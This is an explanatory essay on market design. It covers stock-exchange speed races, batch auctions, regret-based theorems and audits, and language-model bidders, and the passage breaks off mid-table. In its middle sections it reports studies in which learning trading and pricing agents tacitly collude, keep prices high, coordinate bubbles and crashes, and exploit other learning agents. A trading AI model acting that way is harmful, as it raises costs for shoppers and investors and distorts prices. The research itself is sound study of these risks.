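An online marketplace decides which sellers shoppers see first, but a stock exchange fills the best-priced offers first and, among those at the same price, the earliest. Most exchanges run a continuous limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a given number of shares at a given price. When a new order arrives, the exchange immediately matches it with the best offer on the other side or, if none is good enough, adds it to the list.

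The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one is always first, even if many traders see the same news at the same moment and have equally fast equipment. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that these rules date from the era of human trading, and that computers apply them far more literally than people did.

### Picking off a stale quote

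Suppose Ann's program makes a market in a fund that tracks a share index. It offers to buy 1,000 shares at 99.99 and to sell 1,000 at 100.01. Then index futures jump in Chicago, and the fund is now worth 100.10. Ann's program sends a message to cancel its offer to sell, while Ben's sends an order to buy at 100.01. Ben gains 0.09 a share, or 90 in total, at Ann's expense if his order arrives before her message, and nothing if it arrives after.

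Ann can lose money even if her program is as fast as her rivals'. If ten equally fast rivals go for her offer, one of them gets there before her ten times out of eleven, so each jump costs her about $82 on average. She has to recover this from ordinary investors. If she trades 10,000 shares with them between jumps, she needs another 0.8 cents a share, so she quotes a wider spread.

A faster connection would help Ann protect her own quotes and trade against Ben's before he can update them, so Ben needs one too. Aldridge describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm has a reason to invest in speed, but if both do, they pay for the equipment and neither gets ahead. The equipment includes microwave links between cities and space on the rooftops of exchanges. Whether to join the race is partly up to the programs' owners, because a program can't get a faster connection by learning.

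### One price for the whole batch

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them together at a single price. Traders couldn't see each other's new orders until the interval ended.

Suppose one batch contains orders to buy 400 shares at up to 100.12, 600 at up to 100.10 and 500 at up to 100.08. It also contains orders to sell 300 shares at 100.06 or more, 500 at 100.10 or more and 600 at 100.12 or more.

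| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.08 | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| 100.09 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 100.10 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 100.11 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 100.12 | 400 | 1,400 | 400 |

More shares can trade at 100.10 than at any other price, so everyone who trades pays or receives 100.10, including the seller who would have accepted 100.06. The buyers who offered 100.12 get all 400 shares they wanted. That leaves 400 shares for the buyers who offered 100.10, who wanted 600 in total, so each of them gets two-thirds of their order, regardless of whose order arrived first.

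Under this rule, Ann has until the end of the interval to cancel a stale offer. If the futures jump halfway through an interval of a tenth of a second, she has 50,000 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cancel, and it doesn't matter that Ben is 10 microseconds faster. His advantage counts only if the news arrives so late that his order makes the deadline and her cancellation misses it. That can happen in only about 10 of the interval's 100,000 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth of the time.

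Even in that window, Ben may have rivals who are just as fast. Under the continuous rule, the first trader to offer 100.01 gets the shares. In a batch, the shares go to whoever offers the most, so competition pushes the price Ann receives up towards 100.10.

### Measuring the races

Budish and colleagues estimated that the trade in this example, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. The two prices move together over longer periods, but over very short intervals they stop doing so, which gives the fastest trader a chance to profit. Competition had raised the speed a trader needed to exploit these chances without making them smaller or rarer.

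One trade doesn't show how much speed matters overall, and most races can't be seen in ordinary market data, which include orders that trade or join the book but not failed attempts to buy or cancel. Aquilina and colleagues therefore used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which the UK's financial regulator had obtained under its legal powers. The records held about 2.2 billion messages, covering 350 stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

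The 100 largest stocks each had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these stocks.

The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Three firms won 55% of the races. Of the offers picked off in races, the six most active firms took 80% but had posted only 42%, so much of the money came from other firms.

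These small sums added up to 0.0053% of the value of trading outside races. Investors paid a spread of just over 0.03%, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

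The 17% saving is calculated rather than observed. It assumes that a new rule would end the races completely and that market makers would pass on everything they saved. The global figure is also extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. Aquilina and colleagues say the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about but significant for large investors.

### Three objections to batches

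Because a later order can reflect later news, traders might wait until the end of each batch to submit, as snipers do at eBay's hard close. But sniping works on eBay because rivals can see an early bid and respond to it, whereas orders in a batch stay sealed. If everyone waits, the result is still a sealed auction with up-to-date orders. A small race remains for the last few microseconds, and it matters more as the time between batches gets shorter.

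Trading in batches also makes traders wait. Aldridge argues that prices can't reflect news between auctions, and that even the most urgent traders wait half an interval on average. In Aldridge's simulation, traders were 52% better off overall in a continuous market than in a batch market. Aldridge also cites a model by Du and Zhu in which auctions should take place far more often than news arrives if the timing of the news is unpredictable.

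How strong this objection is depends on the time between auctions. With auctions every tenth of a second, the average wait is a twentieth of a second, and there would be about 600 auctions for every race that Aquilina and colleagues counted in a large stock. An interval that short seems compatible with Du and Zhu's result. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) cites Jusselin and colleagues, who used data from the exchange operator Euronext to find the best interval and concluded that auctions often outperform continuous order books. It also cites research on markets that alternate between the two.

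The third objection is that exchanges may not want to switch to batches. According to a summary of a talk by Budish, published by a16z crypto, modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would give up part of that income. Cheaper trading might attract enough investors to make up for it, but the exchange would take the risk alone, and its rivals could copy the design if it succeeded. A regulator could remove this problem by requiring all exchanges to switch together, but it would be imposing a design that has had little practical testing.

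### Exchanges that have used batches or delays

Major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), but some have tried related ideas. Taiwan's stock exchange ran on batches for years, and Aldridge summarizes two studies of changes to them. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange cut the interval between batches from 25 seconds to 5. Overall market quality improved, but the evidence on how efficiently prices reflected information was mixed.

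In 2020 the exchange switched to continuous trading. Shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more efficient, but the efficiency of large companies' prices barely changed. The fastest traders took a larger share of the profits, and individual investors lost more on smaller companies' shares.

This is the best evidence against batches, because it comes from a whole market that changed its rule. But a 5-second interval is fifty times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggested, and ending such long waits may explain much of the improvement. Individual investors' losses are also roughly what we would expect if continuous trading rewards speed.

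In Europe, several exchanges run periodic auctions alongside their continuous markets. A review by the regulator ESMA found that 99.9% of orders in these auctions were pegged to prices set elsewhere, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. These auctions therefore don't test whether trading in batches would produce good prices on its own. They also don't stop the race for speed, because traders still race on the continuous markets.

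The US exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This gives the exchange time to update offers that its customers have pegged to the wider market, but it doesn't change which order arrives first. The delay helps less with an ordinary fixed-price offer, because a message to cancel the offer is delayed just as long as an order to trade against it.

### Speculators that learn to hold back

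A rule that ends the race for speed could still leave learning agents free to collude. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several Q-learning agents have better information than others. In each round, these agents learn the value of a new asset and choose how much to trade. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random, while another group of investors ignores news about the asset and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total flow of orders and sets one price, trying to keep it accurate without holding too much of the asset.

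A simplified example shows what the agents gain by holding back. Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents both know that an asset is worth 10 more than its current price. Each unit they buy raises the price by 1.

| Units Ann buys | Units Ben buys | Rise in price | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 2.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3.75 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 14.1 | 9.4 |

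The first row is the one-shot equilibrium. Both agents earn more if they buy only 2.5 units each, but then either could gain by buying more. Holding back also leaves the price 5 below the asset's true value instead of 3.33 below, so other investors learn less from it.

The agents can sustain this restraint by punishing deviations. They can't see each other's orders, but they remember the last price and the last asset's value. If the price rose by 6.25 when it should have risen by 5, someone probably bought too much, so all the agents trade aggressively for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy.

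Dou and colleagues describe how agents that know nothing about their rivals learn when to trade cautiously and when to trade aggressively. Early on, while rivals trade at random, aggressive trading is profitable, so all the agents adopt it. It then earns less because everyone is doing it, and the agents lower their estimates of its value. Through occasional experiments, they discover that cautious trading is more profitable after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. Cautious trading keeps price moves moderate, which leads to more cautious trading. After a large price move, aggressive trading is still the most profitable choice, so the agents return to it, and this works as a punishment.

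This route depends on informative prices. If noise traders randomly push the price up or down by several points, no one can infer Ann's order from a rise of 6.25. The route also fails when few investors ignore the news, because the informed agents then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they know, and prices become too uninformative for the agents to police each other.

In those conditions the agents still earned collusive profits because of an error in how they learn. Suppose noise traders buy heavily and push the price up by another 5. An agent buying 3.33 units earns 16.7 less, while one buying 2.5 units earns 12.5 less. Bad luck therefore lowers an agent's estimate of the profit from aggressive trading more sharply, and the agent stops trading that way, so the estimate stays too low. Good luck raises the estimate too far, but the agent then keeps trading aggressively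 and soon corrects it. Over time the agents discard aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. This error is the "artificial stupidity" mentioned earlier. Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence".

| Market conditions | What keeps agents trading cautiously |
|---|---|
| Little noise trading and many investors who ignore news | Punishment after large price moves |
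| Heavy noise trading, or few investors who ignore news | A shared learning error |

When the agents collude by either route, the market becomes less liquid and prices become less informative, Goldstein (2026) reports.

Brown (2025, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*) objects to calling this collusion because the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. The objection is more to the word than to the result, since tacit collusion by definition involves no agreement. But the word has legal consequences. Dou and colleagues note that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so profits made this way largely escape it.

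The result is less certain for markets with many traders. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, cites simulations by Cartea and others in which similar behavior disappeared with five or more dealers. The behavior also seemed to occur only when all the dealers used the same algorithm and started learning together. Pastushkov's own simulation had 100 traders, each learning by trial and error whether to pay for information and how much of its wealth to invest. These traders still often learned to hold back, but they all used the same algorithm, so the simulation doesn't show what traders using different algorithms would do.

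### Speculators that plan

The Q-learning agents react to the last round. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have since studied agents that plan for how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* models a market where some investors buy because prices have been rising, and the traders who might bet against them have limited money.

According to Goldstein, planning agents learn to build and unwind price bubbles together, which makes prices more volatile and causes crash-like reversals. Suppose an asset is worth 100. The agents buy together and push the price to 105, trend-following investors carry it to 115, and the agents sell to them on the way up and down. An agent acting alone might not move the price enough to attract these investors, and one that sells too early could spoil the plan for the rest.

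This affects more people than cautious trading does, because it moves prices away from an asset's true value, while cautious trading only slows their approach to it. Testing each program alone would be unlikely to reveal it. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Goldstein argues that regulators have to study trading algorithms together, because each one learns from an environment made up of the others.

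### A market maker and a market taker

The agents in these models are rivals on the same side of the market. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) study two agents on opposite sides. A market maker decides how strongly each trade moves the price, and a market taker decides how much to buy or sell. Both hold cash and shares, and each adjusts its strategy in small steps to increase its wealth, valuing its shares at the current price.

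Suppose each agent holds 100 shares at a price of 10. The taker buys one share from the maker, and the trade moves the price to 10.50. The taker pays 10.50 for a share now worth 10.50, so it neither gains nor loses on that share, but its original 100 shares gain 50 in value. The maker also gains 50. Both agents therefore benefit when purchases move the price up a lot and sales move it down only a little.

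Foscari and colleagues call a pair of strategies collusive if the price pulls away without limit from what it would have been had trades not moved it. If a is the proportional rise after a purchase, b the proportional fall after a sale, and φ the probability that the taker buys, this happens when

φ log(1 + a) + (1 − φ) log(1 − b) > 0

When the taker buys half the time, and a is 2% and b is 1%, the left side is about 0.005, so the price drifts upward by roughly half a percent a round. Foscari and colleagues proved that simple learning leads the two agents to strategies of this kind, even when trades are small and barely move the price.

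The gains exist only on paper. The total amounts of cash and shares are fixed, and the model has no outsiders to buy at the inflated price, so the two agents can't both turn their gains into money. The benchmark also differs from the one used so far. Each agent pursues only its immediate gain, so the rising price may be what one-shot competition produces in this game. The result is better read as a warning about rewarding trading agents for the market value of what they hold when their own trades set that value.

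### Have researchers tested batches with learning agents?

No known experiment puts the same learning agents into both a continuous market and a batch market and compares the results. Several of the simulations above already work like batch markets, so they offer a partial answer. In Dou and colleagues' model, all orders in a round trade at one price, and Pastushkov's market collects every trader's demand before it sets a price. Being faster gives no advantage in either, yet the agents learned to hold back. Batch trading alone therefore doesn't prevent tacit collusion, though these simulations can't show whether collusion would be more or less common under continuous trading.

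Lussange and Gutkin (2023), in *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality*, come closest to testing the effect of timing. They simulated 500 agents that learn to forecast prices and trade, in a market calibrated to 642 London stocks. The market handled each round's orders in random order, so no agent gained by being early. Market quality improved when agents traded more frequently, but each round stood for roughly a trading day, so this is weak evidence against making traders wait a tenth of a second between batches.

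A direct test would give the same agents the same news under both rules and vary the length of the batch. It would need to measure collusive profits as well as losses on stale quotes, because a longer batch could affect both. For instance, if a longer batch pooled more random orders, agents might find it harder to detect a rival's deviation but be more likely to fall into the shared learning error.

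## Can market rules come with guarantees when agents learn?

Most results so far come from simulations, each covering particular algorithms in a particular market. Marketplaces don't choose their users' software, so a designer would prefer a theorem that holds for a whole class of programs. Most theorems of this kind describe programs by their regret.

### What regret measures

Over a series of rounds, an agent's regret for not using the best fixed action throughout is

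maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where aₜ is the agent's action in round t, bₜ is what its rivals did, and u is the agent's payoff. Suppose Ann's agent takes part in first-price auctions for items worth 10 to her. It can bid 3, 6 or 9, and Ben alternates between 2 and 5.

| Round | Ben's bid | Ann's bid | Ann's gain | Gain from 3 | Gain from 6 | Gain from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
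| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 |

The best fixed bid, 6, would have earned 16. Ann's agent also earned 16, so its regret is zero, even though it twice bid 9 when 6 would have won. Swap regret accounts for this mistake by comparing the agent's earnings with what it would have earned if every use of each bid had been replaced with the best alternative for that bid. Replacing 9 with 6 would have raised the total to 22, so the swap regret is 6.

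A no-regret agent's average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever its rivals do. A no-swap-regret agent meets the same condition for swap regret, which is harder to do. There are known methods for building both. Multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method, gives each bid a weight, raises the weight according to what the bid would have earned, and picks bids with probabilities proportional to their weights.

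Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, meaning it rarely chooses an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. In the table, the averages are 3.5 for a bid of 3, 4 for a bid of 6 and 1 for a bid of 9. If Ben kept alternating for long enough, a mean-based agent would nearly always bid 6.

These assumptions have some support from real markets. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of the search engine Bing in which most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning.

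A designer gets much stronger guarantees by assuming that agents have no swap regret, rather than only no regret. If every bidder in a first-price auction is a no-swap-regret agent, the bidder with the highest value almost always ends up winning and pays about the second-highest value. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that this need not hold for ordinary no-regret agents. In their example, two bidders who both value an item at 1 always bid the same amount as each other, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. Each bidder earns about 0.271 a round, and no fixed bid would have earned more than 0.27, so neither has any regret. The seller receives 0.46 on average, instead of the nearly 1 that no-swap-regret bidders would pay.

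### First-price auctions with mean-based bidders

Adding the mean-based assumption rules out many of these low-revenue outcomes. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2021) studied bidders whose values never change and who bid in whole units below their value. The result depends on how many bidders share the highest value, v.

| Bidders with the highest value | Where their bids end up |
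|---|---|
| Three or more | v − 1 |
| Two | both at v − 1 or both at v − 2, in almost every round |
| One | possibly no equilibrium |

The proof works upwards from the lowest bid. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10. A bid of 0 can only win a tie against another 0, but a bid of 1 beats every 0 and costs only 1 more. Bidding 1 therefore comes to earn both agents more on average than bidding 0, and they almost stop bidding 0. Now 1 can only win ties, so 2 does better, and so on up to 8. The process can stop there, because tying at 8 earns each bidder 1 on average, the same as winning outright at 9. With three bidders, a tie at 8 earns each only two-thirds on average, so they go on to 9.

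With a single top bidder, the item can still go to the bidder who values it most even if the bids never reach an equilibrium. In Deng and colleagues' example, one bidder values the item at 10 and two others value it at 7. The top bidder always bids 7, while the other two take turns bidding 6 and then both bid 1 in every third round. The bids are not an equilibrium because the top bidder could have won that third round with a bid of 2. But always bidding 2 would win only every third round and earn 2.67 on average, less than the 3 from always bidding 7. The top bidder wins every round, and the seller always gets 7.

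Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if the bids of two mean-based bidders settle into a stable pattern, then whatever their values, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the other bidder's value.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning agents bid far below this level. They were not mean-based, because they compared bids using outdated estimates. Telling them the minimum winning bid largely corrected this, so the feedback rule can help bring some agents' behavior closer to what the theorems assume.

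### Agents that avoid dominated actions

A theorem from June 2026 covers a wider class of agents and applies to pricing as well as auctions. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* calls an action "empirically dominated" if some other single action would have earned more in almost every round so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never choose such actions.

According to the theorem, when all the players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, they eventually almost entirely stop using any action that repeated elimination can remove. Elimination first removes every dominated action, meaning one that yields a lower payoff than some other action whatever the rivals do. It then removes any actions that are dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeats until there are none left.

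Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market shows how this lowers prices. Under its demand formula, a seller's best reply to the highest permitted price, 1.97, is about 1.68. If the rival charges less, the best reply is lower still, so 1.68 always earns more than any higher price. Once both agents have dropped the prices above 1.68, the highest price worth charging is the best reply to 1.68, which is about 1.56. The next step lowers it to 1.51, and further steps bring it closer to the competitive price of 1.47. The agents drop prices that are too low in the same way, starting from the lowest.

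To prove that the agents follow these steps, suppose one action earns less than another against everything the rivals still regularly do. The first action can earn more only in rounds when rivals use actions they have nearly abandoned, and the share of such rounds shrinks to zero. The first action therefore becomes empirically dominated, and the agent gives it up too.

The paper proves that when two sellers have equal costs and face this type of demand, prices end up within two price steps of the competitive price. With Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices, that limit is about 1.55, compared with a monopoly price of 1.93. In million-round simulations of this market, multiplicative weights and another mean-based method settled at the competitive price.

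All mean-based agents and all no-swap-regret agents are domination-avoiding. So are agents that use multiplicative weights with a learning rate that shrinks over time, even though they aren't mean-based. A domination-avoiding agent remains domination-avoiding when it is given a limited memory and runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each remembered situation.

The guarantee doesn't cover all ordinary no-regret agents. The paper proves that they can sustain prices as high as they like when shoppers always buy from one of two sellers. Suppose the competitive price is 2, but both sellers charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest. Each earns 9.95 a round on average. A seller that always charged 8 would earn about 7.1, because it would give up the large profits from the rare rounds at 1,000. The best fixed price, about 993, would earn 9.92, so neither seller has any regret. But each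 has a swap regret of about 7 a round, because charging 8 whenever it charged 10 would have added about 2, and charging 993 whenever it charged 1,000 would have added about 5.

Q-learning agents with a memory also fall outside the class, because they give weight to future payoffs. If such an agent has learned that a price cut starts a price war, it keeps its price high even though cutting would earn more in nearly every round. The title's "cannot collude" therefore applies only to agents that ignore how their current price affects later prices.

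Agents can fall outside the theorem even without foresight. Banchio and Mantegazza's agents had no memory, yet they mostly invested in the shared pool, which was a dominated action, so they can't have been domination-avoiding.

The theorem also guarantees little in markets where elimination removes few actions. With a coarse tick, several prices can each be a best reply to itself, and all of them survive. In a second-price auction, a bid below the bidder's value often earns the same as a truthful one, so it isn't strictly dominated.

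Theorems like this describe long-run behavior and may give almost no indication of how soon agents will reach it. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that two mean-based no-regret sellers of identical products end up at competitive prices, but their upper limit on the time needed includes a factor of k³ᵏ, where k is the number of permitted prices. With 20 prices, that factor is about 10⁷⁸. Actual agents can be much faster, as the million-round simulations show, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

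### When owners misreport to their own agents

In a second-price auction, a person bidding directly should bid their true value. But Kolumbus and Nisan found that when an agent learns to bid for someone, that person can do better by giving the agent a false value.

Suppose two multiplicative-weights agents bid in a long series of second-price auctions, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.5. The first soon wins every time. All its bids above 0.5 then earn the same, so it spreads its bids evenly over that range. The second agent loses whatever it bids, so it doesn't learn to bid its full value of 0.5, and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. In the simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, although the second-highest value was 0.5.

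Now suppose the first owner's true value is only 0.4. If she reports 0.4, her agent loses every auction and she gains nothing. If she reports 1, her agent behaves as before, wins every auction at an average price of 0.27 and earns her 0.13 a round.

The same lie would cost her money in a first-price auction. Her agent would win at a price of about 0.5, and she would lose 0.1 each time. The winner pays about the other bidder's reported value, so the owners are in effect bidding against each other in a second-price auction, where neither can gain by lying.

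This reverses the textbook advice about the two formats and conflicts with the Q-learning results on revenue. Q-learning agents paid nearly full value under second-price rules and far less under first-price rules, while multiplicative-weights agents did the opposite. The Q-learning bidders had equal values and the multiplicative-weights bidders had unequal ones, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a seller who doesn't know the bidders' algorithms can't be sure which format will bring in more revenue.

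A long initial period of random bidding restores the truthful result in second-price auctions, according to earlier work that Kolumbus and Nisan cite. The weaker agent then sometimes wins, so it has a chance to learn that higher bids are more profitable. Kolumbus and Nisan add that the revenue loss should be smaller with many advertisers whose values vary.

First-price rules don't ensure honest reports when there is more than one item to win. With two advertising slots, one bringing twice as many clicks as the other, Kolumbus and Nisan calculate that one owner benefits from exaggerating as much as possible and the other from understating. The seller then receives 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both owners report truthfully.

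### A seller that exploits a learning buyer

So far the rules have stayed fixed while the agents learned. A seller that knows how a buyer's agent learns can profit by changing the price over time.

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, with the numbers scaled up, a seller offers an item to one buyer in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 1 to the buyer in half the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 1 a round, or 1,200 in total. The buyer's agent is mean-based and keeps separate averages for each value.

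The seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 4 from then on.

| Value to the buyer | Gain per purchase, first 600 rounds | Gain per purchase, afterwards | When the agent stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | round 800 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | the end |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | never |

The free rounds give buying a high average payoff, and the losses take a long time to bring that average down to zero. When the item is worth 2, the agent keeps overpaying until the last round. Between rounds 600 and 800 it buys every time, earning the seller 800. After that it buys half the time, earning the seller another 800. The total of 1,600 is a third more than the best fixed price earns.

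The seller can collect almost the full value of 2,400 by offering more options with carefully timed free and expensive periods. Braverman and colleagues proved that this works against any mean-based buyer, even if the seller doesn't know how often each value occurs. The buyer still has no regret, because it would have earned no more by never buying.

Owners can protect themselves in two ways. The first is to stop the agent from bidding above the item's value in auctions where such bids never help. The seller can then no longer lure the agent into overpaying, but can still earn more than the best fixed price would by running a first-price auction whose minimum bid falls over time. In the example, one such scheme earns 1,400.

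The second is a better algorithm, which also compares the agent's results with those it would have had by acting as if the item were worth less. When the item is worth 2, the agent would find that it would have done better to stop buying at round 800, as it did when the item was worth 1. Braverman and colleagues proved that no selling strategy can do noticeably better than the best fixed price against such an agent.

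This construction has only one buyer. With several buyers, a seller who gave items away this freely would sometimes give them to the wrong one. But Braverman and colleagues point out that a company may be the only bidder for its own name on a search engine, which can change the minimum price the company faces. The mean-based property that guarantees good outcomes under fixed first-price rules also lets whoever can change the rules exploit an agent.

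### High prices without threats

A similar weakness appears when sellers compete. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied two sellers of identical products that cost nothing to make. Shoppers buy from the cheaper seller as long as its price is no more than 1, so the monopoly price is 1 and competition should push prices close to zero.

Suppose Ann's shop uses a no-regret agent, while Ben's shop draws its price at random between 0 and 1 in every round, regardless of Ann's price. If Ann charges p, she sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Her agent therefore learns to charge 0.50, which earns her 0.25. Ben sells whenever his price is below 0.50, which earns him 0.125 on average. Shoppers pay 0.375 on average, even though Ben sets his prices at random.

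Ben can do much better with a different mix of prices. He charges close to 1 about 37% of the time and otherwise charges between 0.37 and 1, mostly near the lower end. He chooses the mix so that Ann's agent does best by charging just below 1 and selling only when he charges more. Each seller then earns about 0.37 a round, and shoppers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed average prices above two-thirds of the monopoly price for grids of up to 200 prices, although they could prove only a much lower level.

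Ben's prices never respond to anything, and Ann's agent only looks for the most profitable response to them, so neither seller punishes the other. If her agent is no-swap-regret, neither owner could gain noticeably by switching to any other program.

The example therefore fits neither Calvano and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires rewards and punishments, nor their alternative explanation for high prices, a failure to optimize. An investigator who forced one seller to cut its price for a round would see no retaliation. A ban on programs that react to rivals' prices would still allow Ben's program, which is the one that keeps prices high.

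Existing law is even less suited to such a case because Ann and Ben have no deal. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that US law has relied on banning secret deals between sellers for more than a century.

The example depends on Ben committing to his mix of prices. If he replaced it with a mean-based no-regret agent, prices would become competitive. A guarantee that holds when every seller uses a certain kind of program can therefore fail when one seller doesn't.

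### Auditing sellers for regret

A regulator could require every seller to show that its prices have low regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose such an audit. It tests each seller separately and doesn't need the program's source code or the rivals' records. For each round, the seller hands over

- the probabilities with which its program chose among the possible prices
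- the price it actually charged
- how much it sold

The regulator also needs a range of plausible values for the seller's unit cost. It uses these data to estimate the seller's swap regret, adds a margin of error and compares the total with a limit.

The records don't show what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the audit estimates this from the rounds in which the program charged those prices. A sale at a price the program chose with 5% probability counts 20 times, to make up for how rarely that price appeared. This works only if the program tries every price now and then.

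The amount of data could be a serious obstacle. Suppose there are ten possible prices and the program tries each at least 1% of the time. By the paper's formula, about 6.8 billion rounds would be enough to reduce the margin of error to 5% of the highest price with 95% confidence. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a real audit might need far fewer, but a shop that changes its prices every 15 minutes produces only about 35,000 rounds a year. A seller whose program doesn't already experiment would also have to set a tenth of its prices at random.

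*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that a seller try every price, since a seller may have innocent reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For untried prices, the refined test assumes the sales that would make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data. The seller passes if its regret is low even under that assumption.

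The audit would catch Ben. Ann charges just below 1, so in hindsight he could have undercut her slightly in every round and earned almost 1 instead of 0.37. He didn't because her agent would soon have lowered its price, but regret is calculated as if her prices would have stayed the same. For the same reason, the audit would also catch sellers that rely on threats.

It tests swap regret because ordinary regret is too easy to keep low. Hartline, Long and Zhang describe a seller that can recognize shoppers unwilling to pay much and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned the seller more, but charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have. The refined version adds a market where neither seller has this information. One seller manipulates a mean-based rival into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds,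 yet both still have vanishing ordinary regret.

The audit can miss a seller that behaves as if its costs were higher than they are. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where a unit costs 1, suppose both sellers charge 1.78, well above the competitive price. That would be a seller's best reply to its rival if a unit cost about 1.35, so a regulator that considers 1.35 plausible would have to let the seller pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang's simulated Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the permitted range of costs was narrow and passed when it was too wide. Regulators would still have to investigate what each product costs to supply. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

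A seller whose program is bad at setting prices would also fail the test, even without colluding. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this error because low-regret algorithms are available to every seller, so requiring sellers to use one would not be a heavy burden.

A harder question is whether the law should require a seller to ignore how its rivals will respond. In a 1988 case that the same paper quotes, Judge Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore those responses. The audit makes such an order enforceable, at least for software. But it would also fail a program that keeps its price up only because it correctly predicts that a rival would match any cut. US courts have so far not treated that behavior as illegal on its own.

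## Do language model agents respond to market rules as theory predicts?

Language model agents can respond to a market rule as soon as they read it, but they also bring habits from their training text that may not suit the auction. The wording of the rules and the format in which agents must state their choices may therefore matter as much as the payoffs.

Zhu and colleagues found one such habit in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it bid against two rivals under three rules, in which the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. In equilibrium, a bidder in this position bids two-thirds of its value under the first rule, its full value under the second and twice its value under the third. GPT-4o bid 82%, 88% and 88% of its value. Whatever the rule, it proposed in most of its written plans to bid a little below its value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only under the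 first rule.

### Making the safe choice obvious

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy in a sealed second-price auction, but the reason isn't obvious. Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and is tempted to bid 7. At worst, she gains nothing by bidding 10, while at best, she wins the item for almost nothing by bidding 7 and gains nearly 10. To see that 10 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

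In an ascending clock auction, she doesn't have to make that comparison. If she leaves when the price is 7, she gains nothing, while if she stays and plans to leave at 10, at worst she also gains nothing. Once the price reaches 10, staying longer can't earn her anything.

Economists call this kind of rule obviously strategy-proof. At any point where a participant could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Li introduced the idea in 2017 and found in experiments that people bid better in a clock auction than in a sealed-bid one.

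Zhu and colleagues tested whether the same holds for four language models. Three bidders competed in each auction, with values between $0 and $49. The clock price rose in 50-cent steps, and bidders could not see when rivals left, so the clock gave them no extra information. The table shows the average difference between an agent's bid or exit price and its value.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
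|---|---|---|
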